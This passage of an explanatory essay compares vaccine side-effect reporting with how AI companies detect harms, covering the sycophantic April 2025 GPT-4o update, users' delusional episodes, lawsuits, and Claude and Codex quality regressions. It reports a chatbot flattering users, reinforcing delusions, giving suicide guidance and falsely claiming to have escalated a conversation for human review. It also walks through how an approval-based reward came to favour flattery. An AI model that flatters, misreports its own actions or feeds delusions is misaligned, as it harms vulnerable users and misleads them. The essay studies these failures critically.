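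A surge in reports can also make the important ones harder to find. Nearly one in five of the new reports met the definition of serious, which suggests close to 200,000 serious reports in 2021 alone. According to The BMJ, a CDC article from 2015 implied that the agency could request medical records for only a few thousand serious reports a year. The CDC's procedures called for more staff if the number of reports rose sharply, but reports can increase faster than an agency can train people to review them.

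### The government's own use of VAERS

In May 2025 the CDC and the FDA began to publish follow-up reports as well as the first report of each event. This gave outside researchers a fuller record, but the CDC warned that the extra entries were about events already in VAERS. Anyone who compared the number of entries before and after the change would see a false rise in side effects.

In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, the FDA's chief vaccine regulator at the time, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. He based this on a review of deaths reported to VAERS. Reviewing individual reports is better than counting them, and can sometimes provide strong evidence that a vaccine caused a death, for example if a child dies of myocarditis days after a dose and an autopsy finds no infection. But the memo did not include details of the cases, so outside scientists could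 not check the conclusion.

The dispute grew in October 2026, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming US health secretary, announced a campaign to study and document health problems after vaccination. Aboulenein (2026), in *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, reported that the measures include a clinic for people with such problems, an update of VAERS, and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to it. The department would also require electronic health records to capture side effects. Kennedy's department, HHS (2026), said the measures would improve how the government identifies and investigates these problems. Jake Scott, a doctor, predicted the opposite in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University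 of Minnesota.

Paying doctors to report side effects could reduce under-reporting, which hid about half of the RotaShield cases. Busy doctors now have little reason to fill in a form. But if payment doubled the number of reports without any change in the vaccines, the new count could not be compared with those from earlier years. Doctors would also have a reason to report weak suspicions, and someone would have to investigate them. Health records are more promising because researchers could use them to calculate rates, provided that the system recorded illnesses in the same way for everyone, whether or not a doctor suspected a vaccine.

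More reports will be of little use if nobody can act on them. In 1999 the CDC alerted its vaccine advisory committee within weeks of the tenth RotaShield report, and the committee withdrew its recommendation that October. In 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 of the committee's members and chose new ones, many of whom shared his views. In March 2026 a federal court found that he and his department had broken the law in reshaping the committee. As of October, the court's order still prevented it from meeting to make recommendations.

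## ChatGPT's flattering update and users who lost touch with reality

A parent who suspected RotaShield of causing harm could send a report to VAERS, and someone would read it. ChatGPT's users could respond more quickly, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on each answer. The clicks showed whether users liked an answer, not whether it had helped them, but OpenAI also used the clicks to train new versions of the chatbot.

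### How approval entered the training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them using several *reward signals* for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

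A simplified example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w in the total, the scores are

frank answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer beats the frank one once w is more than 1/3. If w starts at 0 and engineers separately test two changes that each raise it by 0.2, the frank answer stays ahead in both tests. Together the changes raise w to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

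### The tests and the "vibe check"

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known inside the company as HH did best in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

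The safety tests were mostly about malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. None measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for the model discouraged it. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it called a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By their account, people inside the company had identified the problem and managers released the update anyway. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried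 about tone and style, which would mean the company missed the problem.

In both accounts, OpenAI had to choose between good figures and a few people's sense that something was wrong. It went with the figures, and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, because a handful of experts can be fussy about tone, and a company that ignored its users whenever its staff disliked something would also make many bad decisions.

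But the A/B test was a weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the new version partly to win thumbs-up clicks and then counted such clicks as evidence that it was better. If the training had taught the model to flatter people, the flattery would also have raised its score in the test. Only the vibe check didn't depend on whether users were pleased or on whether someone had already written a test for the fault.

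### Four days in April

On the Friday when the update reached all users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users began complaining right away. One had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

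By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Officials in Flint took a year and a half to switch back to the city's old water source. OpenAI had several advantages. Anyone could check the complaints by typing in a silly idea, some of the company's staff already shared the users' doubts, and the old version was ready to restore. The company also didn't have to pay for anyone's injuries.

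The complaints do not show that most people disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and one in a thousand users would have been enough to fill social media. The average user may have preferred the flattering version, as the A/B test suggested. OpenAI did not need to know whether this was true, because it already regarded sycophancy as a fault, and a few screenshots were enough to prove that the model was sycophantic.

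OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. It promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and to let volunteers try some updates first. It also said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations, which it hadn't done this time.

However, OpenAI rolled back only one step, to a version from late March known as GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before. Public complaints had got rid of the most obvious flattery, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using a model that OpenAI thought was too flattering.

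### Emails from delighted users

In March 2025, before HH was public, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails. The senders said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

These emails were probably the earliest reports of the more serious harm, but the people who sent them thought something wonderful had happened. A company that sorted its mail into complaints and compliments would have put them with the compliments.

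OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch the problem either. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, as the law required, material about child sexual exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Some employees had seen the danger years before. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested how an earlier OpenAI model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

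An A/B test could have detected this kind of harm if anyone had designed it to. Suppose 100,000 users had an old version and 100,000 had a new one, and in a given week 70 people in the first group (the rate OpenAI later estimated) and 105 in the second showed signs of psychosis or mania. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so a team counting such cases would notice it. But OpenAI was measuring approval and return visits, and 35 more people in distress would barely affect either. If anything, they would have made the new version look slightly better, because people in a delusion often came back for many hours a day. The test would also have had to run for weeks, because the delusions usually took that long to develop.

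Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could speak to spirits in another dimension, and it told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him instructions for tying a noose.

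### Allan Brooks tries to report it

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, had no psychiatric history. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the internet. He kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to a review by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast. The delusion lasted nearly a month.

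When he realised that none of it was true, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and a few hours later it said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT had made up both claims. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the whole transcript of more than a million words and asked the company about these messages (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to its staff. Another user, whom police shot dead in April after he had sought his own death, had also believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

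Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He said that ChatGPT had harmed him psychologically, offered the full transcripts, and warned that others might not get away in time. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked whether anyone had read his email. In its next reply, the company explained that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested that he click thumbs-down on bad answers. He sent more detail, including files of excerpts, but the company again did not engage with it.

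Brooks's report was much better evidence than most VAERS reports because he had a record of every word ChatGPT had produced. A doctor who reports a bowel obstruction knows only that it followed a vaccination. The transcript proved that ChatGPT had encouraged a false belief for weeks and then falsely claimed to have reported it, though it did not prove that Brooks would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company might have been able to find similar conversations without waiting for complaints.

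Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and are mostly not equipped to help people in crisis. But a help desk was a poor place to send Brooks's report. Its staff could answer his questions about settings, but there was no sign that they had passed his warning to anyone who could change the model. AIR is meant to fill that gap.

### Former users pool their transcripts

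People who had been through similar episodes began to find each other. The Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots, collected transcripts from its members, removed identifying details, and gave the transcripts to researchers with the members' consent.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from 19 people, many of them from the support group. The 391,562 messages were too many to read closely, so they listed 28 features and had another AI model label each message. They checked a sample of 560 by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs about as closely as their own labels matched each other's. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts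 in a third of the cases where users expressed them.

These figures come from people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded transcripts with no sign of delusion. They also didn't compare the transcripts with ordinary conversations. If chatbots also flatter other users in 80% of their messages, the figure wouldn't explain why these 19 people became deluded.

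The transcripts are more useful for studying how the process unfolds. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest, and that claims of sentience tended to appear near such messages. These topics may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to raise them. Either way, a safety test with one question and one answer would miss these patterns.

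Doctors have also begun to publish cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT for his master's thesis and then for personal matters. Over eight weeks of intense use, he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these ideas. He went into hospital, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

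Østergaard considers this evidence that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It is suggestive, particularly because doctors found no drug use or physical illness. But mania often first appears in a person's twenties, and someone who is becoming manic may well talk to a chatbot all night. So intense use could be an early symptom as well as a cause, and one patient's history can't separate the two. Even if the mania would have developed anyway, a friend would probably have questioned his theory about tariffs, whereas ChatGPT agreed with it.

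### How many people?

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often such conversations happened. The Decoder applied them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

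OpenAI warned that the figures were rough and that the categories overlapped. The figures were still a big advance on a list of 50 cases because they had a denominator.

These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, though. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so even a harmless product with 800 million users would have many users with psychotic symptoms. The estimate for psychosis is also sensitive to small errors. A method that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,500 would produce a rate of nearly 0.07% even if no user were ill. But the rate covers only a single week, so the total for a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week.

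OpenAI took its sample after replacing GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, a less flattering model, so the rate might have been higher in the spring. To find out whether the flattering versions caused delusions, the company could compare similar users before and after GG appeared in late March, using the same method for both periods.

Adler doubts that the public should rely on companies for this kind of analysis. A Santa Clara University article on chatbot psychosis quotes his view that they tend to publish material suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". The same article gives OpenAI's other figure for psychosis and mania, 0.01% of messages. Both figures may be correct, but the one for messages sounds much more reassuring. Someone who is delusional for only part of a long conversation counts as one person in the first figure but adds only a few messages to the second.

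### Better scores on new tests

OpenAI now tests for the harms it had missed. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that GPT-5 responded as intended much more often in OpenAI's tests after an October 2025 update.

| Test | Before | After | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
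| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The rise probably overstates the improvement for ordinary users. OpenAI says it built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance from cases its existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent normal use. The old model was therefore bound to do poorly on these tests. OpenAI still estimated a large change in real conversations, with unsatisfactory answers becoming 65% to 80% less common.

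Outside evidence supports some of this. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found it better at recognising mental health problems. But GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, and nearly all the known cases of delusion involved long conversations. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Times that the company had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

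OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another update, released in May 2026. It added *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in later conversations. ChatGPT might then refuse an innocent-looking question because of what the user had written the week before. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company reported that safe responses "improved by 50%". OpenAI did not give the starting figure, so readers can't tell how far unsafe responses fell. A rise in safe responses from 40% to 60% would cut unsafe ones by a third, while a rise from 60% to 90% would cut them by three quarters. The update dealt only with self-harm and harm to others, so it was not designed for someone like Brooks, who wanted to save the world.

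In October 2026 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and judged it an unacceptable risk for young people, with failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The same group had helped to show that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but a model can be much safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough for young teenagers.

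Automated checks can pass some conversations to human reviewers, but there are few of these reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" who cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. If a reviewer could assess 500 users a week, OpenAI would need more than 1,100 reviewers just for the 560,000 people who might be showing signs of psychosis or mania.

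OpenAI says it sends conversations about harming other people to a small trained team, which can ban accounts. It cites privacy as the reason for keeping such teams small. It wants automated systems to find most safety problems, and people to read only cases of serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. Many users would agree, particularly those who tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else. But software would then have to recognise a new kind of harm before any person saw it, and in March 2025 it was people reading strange emails who noticed that something had changed.

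### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. Two legal groups filed seven more suits that November, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) describes another suit, from September 2026, in which a California man alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode before he attempted suicide.

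In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states then subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

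A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to report a fault, and the people who bring one are not a fair sample of users. Their cases mostly involve the worst outcomes, and only those where someone found the conversations. But a company can ignore a subpoena less easily than an email to its help desk, and a court can order it to hand over internal records, much as the tribunal made Queen Mary University of London release the PACE data. As in Woburn, winning damages takes stronger evidence than justifying a precaution. Raine's parents may have to show that ChatGPT contributed to his death, but OpenAI would not have needed such proof to justify stopping the model from explaining how to tie a noose.

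### When people like what harms them

GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but some users hated it. They found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. They campaigned online to keep GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon made it available again to paying subscribers. In October 2025 Altman said the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The goal, according to an accompanying memo, was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

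This is a serious problem for relying on affected users as a check on AI companies. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o were affected users, and it may have harmed some of them. If OpenAI had only counted complaints, theirs would have counted against the safer model. In Woburn and Flint, nobody had to be persuaded that leukaemia or lead was bad, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a false belief will usually think the chatbot is right.

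Anthropic, which has the same commercial interest in pleasing its users, has published the best data on this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases involving false beliefs were the most common, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

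They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their own values, for example by sending a former partner a message it had written. These users often said they regretted doing so.

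Users rated Claude lower when they noticed the harm and higher when they did not. That is a good reason not to treat approval as evidence of safety. It also fits the events of April 2025, when people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them and complained within hours.

The ratings are limited evidence because only some people rate conversations, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People may also be grateful for help with personal problems whatever its quality, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all the subjects they checked.

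A model trained on human preferences will not necessarily learn to mislead people. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and so supplies a reward signal for training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. If the preference model had favoured harmful answers, as users apparently did, the share of harmful answers selected should have risen as the groups grew. It hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour.

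There is also a case for believing users who say a chatbot helps them. Adults can choose friends, religions and hobbies that other people think are bad for them, and an outsider who calls a relationship with a chatbot harmful may be wrong. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with an AI chatbot than on a waiting list. About 3% of users of the companion app Replika interviewed in late 2021 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Someone who felt that GPT-4o had helped them through a bad year might reasonably resent losing it because it harmed others.

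Asking people again later would help tell these cases apart. Brooks would probably have given ChatGPT a thumbs-up in the second week of May and wanted it investigated by the end of the month. Someone a chatbot has really helped should still think so after several weeks away from it. OpenAI promised in 2025 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a follow-up survey would also have to reach people who had quit ChatGPT in horror.

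### What families and former users can see

Former users such as Brooks are unusually good witnesses because they remember believing the chatbot, no longer believe it, and can reread the conversation. But they are also the users who stopped believing. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* includes interviews with people who described their own delusions, and its title suggests one way such a belief can be disproved, which is that an expected event doesn't happen. Beliefs about spirits or a simulated universe may never be tested this way.

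Relatives can notice a change while it is happening. They may see that someone has stopped sleeping, talks about only one thing or has begun writing to politicians, as Østergaard's patient did, and can compare this with how the person was a year earlier. OpenAI cannot see these changes in a transcript. But relatives often don't have access to the person's chats. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in the chatbot before her death. It recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever called. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention specialist, said that people who intend to die need a trained person, and that these tools do not connect them with one.

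After a death, by contrast, the family may be able to read everything, and knowing the outcome can make a message that looked harmless at the time look like an obvious warning. They may also need someone to blame. 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* is about Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and his former partner, Megan Jones, who wants to warn others. She can describe the man she knew and what ChatGPT wrote to him, but she can't know what he would have done without it.

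OpenAI has tried to give some families the missing information in time by alerting parents when a teenager seems to be planning self-harm. An October 2026 report found that these safeguards had failed, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Even alerts that worked would be hard to extend to adults. Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had told no one else, and someone who knew that it might contact her family could decide not to confide in it.

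## Claude: complaints of worse answers that the tests did not confirm

Anyone could check the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery by typing in a silly idea. Four months later, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain about a problem that was much harder to reproduce. By late August 2025, developers were posting examples of broken or contradictory output on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic had secretly weakened its models. Anthropic's tests showed no decline. In September the company confirmed that three technical faults had made Claude's answers worse, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported, but it denied ever lowering quality on purpose to cope with demand.

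### Three faults at once

All three faults were in the systems that run the models. Routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Another fault, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips, called TPUs, caused odd characters or broken code in some answers.

The remaining fault affected how Claude chooses its words. Claude writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from the most likely candidates. The servers found these candidates with a fast, approximate method. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the TPUs, sometimes made this method pick worse ones.

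Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), gives the dates for the routing fault and the compiler bug, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives those for the corrupted output.

| Fault | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
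| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests | 26 August to 5 September |

Anthropic said the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, and that the share rose from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it was 16%. A fault that affects a small percentage of requests can still affect a large percentage of users. If the software routed every request independently, a developer who sent 20 requests in that hour had a 97% chance (1 − 0.84²⁰) of reaching the wrong server at least once. If it tended to send the same person to the same server, fewer people got bad answers, but those people got them repeatedly.

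### Why the tests missed them

Ordinary monitoring checks whether a server responds quickly and without an error message. All three faults could pass that check, because Claude still produced an answer. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in AI services, classifies such faults as "silent" and argues that they persist because nothing flags them.

Anthropic also ran evaluations of Claude's answers, but they "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a passage quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it writes a faulty line of code, then notices and corrects it, the program will pass a test that checks only the finished version, even though the user had to wait and may have seen the mistake.

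An average also hides a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of tasks right, and a fault lowers this to 60% on 5% of requests. The overall accuracy becomes

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%

A loss of 20 points for the people affected lowers the average score by one point. Nobody would notice that on a benchmark of 500 tasks, where chance alone can move the score by about 3.5 points either way. The company would need to run about 25,000 tasks before the fault and another 25,000 during it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it knew which servers were faulty and tested only those, about 80 tasks before the fault and 80 during it would be enough.

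User complaints could have helped find those servers, but a screenshot on Reddit doesn't show which server produced the answer. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback. The rules protect people who tell Claude private things, but also kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they were trying to reproduce.

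The complaints were also contradictory, because each fault had its own symptoms and affected different models at different rates. Anthropic said this produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". VAERS can miss a side effect when doctors file one illness under many codes. Anthropic could miss a fault for the opposite reason, because the same complaint, "Claude has got worse", covered three separate problems.

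Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating feedback without giving up users' privacy. Mike Hearn objected on the forum Hacker News that the company was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small part of a program automatically. He has a good point about the compiler bug, because a unit test can compare the tokens chosen by the fast method with the correct ones, whereas a benchmark detects the bug only if it changes enough final answers.

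### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its programming tool. Staff use and the main product metrics showed no problem, but OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time. Tibo (2025) published the results for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

The team had added a feedback command that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. The team also tested each type of hardware separately and checked whether users were less likely to come back after using particular machines. Return visits had made the flattering version of ChatGPT look good, but here they helped show that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed that hardware.

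The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several small ones, including a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the trouble came from changes in how people used Codex. More sessions were becoming long enough that Codex had to summarise the conversation to make room for more, and its accuracy falls each time it does so.

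The inquiry also missed a fault. In January 2026 a user called johnzfitch found that Codex had been removing settings that other programs use to find fast mathematical software. The fault had been there since 1 October, throughout OpenAI's investigation, but appeared only on computers with certain setups. In one test in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch measured a calculation that took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day and credited the user in its release notes. Codex's code is public, so johnzfitch could trace the fault to the change that introduced it, which most people who complain about a chatbot cannot do.

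### Claude gets worse again

In March 2026 users began complaining about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes, which it described on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
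| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic deliberately made the first change, a default setting that made Claude think less, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits, and Anthropic had judged the loss acceptable. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The company said it never intentionally degrades its models, but this assurance did not cover a default setting that made the same model think less.

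The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that ran without a break would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. The instruction to write shorter answers passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

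Users had also gathered their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, apparently wrote a widely shared analysis which found that Claude no longer read several files before changing code, and that it edited sooner and made more mistakes. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning from users without reducing it. Hiding the reasoning might explain why it looked shorter, but not why Claude read fewer files. Laurenzo also found that the decline began in late February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. So either something else had changed, or part of what she saw was ordinary variation.

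Anthropic began investigating in early March, soon after the complaints started, but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's early public statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The reduced reasoning lasted slightly longer than the routing fault of 2025. Anthropic dealt with the last change much faster, but by then it was already looking for problems.

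Anthropic said users had enabled it to find and fix the faults by sending examples through Claude Code's /feedback command or posting specific ones that engineers could reproduce. It promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release risky changes gradually.

### When the model has not changed

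That spring, some of the evidence that Claude had got worse was flawed. According to a 12 April post announcing results from the benchmark BridgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. But the first test used six tasks and the second used 30. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that on the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen by only about two points, BeInCrypto reported. By Anthropic's dates, the company had already fixed the first two problems when the post appeared and had not yet introduced the third. Still, posts like this one helped to turn developers' frustration into a public controversy, according to VentureBeat.

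People may also become harder to please. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised this possibility a week before Anthropic published its findings. It can't fully explain the complaints, which had at least three identifiable causes, but there is good evidence that it happens.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models they are. A voter can prefer one answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. If the answers seem to have quality qₐ and q_b, and the voter's minimum standard is r, the voter rejects both when

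max(qₐ, q_b) < r

More rejections could therefore mean that the answers have got worse or that people expect more. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

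Individual voters became harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But during 2024, voters who preferred one answer chose the stronger model as often as before, so they had not simply become careless. Voters might have been asking harder questions, and the data did not include the questions. When Chen and colleagues looked only at easy questions in English, rejections still rose by 1.30 points a month, so harder questions probably explain some of the rise but not most of it.

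These voters chose to spend time comparing AI models, and the data end in August 2024, so the rate may differ for ordinary users today. But an increase of this size would easily hide the fault in the earlier example, which lowered average accuracy by one point. A company that watched only its approval ratings could misjudge whether a drop came from a fault or from users' higher standards.

This makes a poll about Google's Gemini hard to interpret. In November 2026, over 60% of the more than 1,200 readers who voted said that Gemini had got worse in recent months (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). Readers who were annoyed with Gemini may have been more likely to vote, and many people might have said the same if Google had changed nothing, but Gemini may still have got worse.

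### Telling a decline from higher standards

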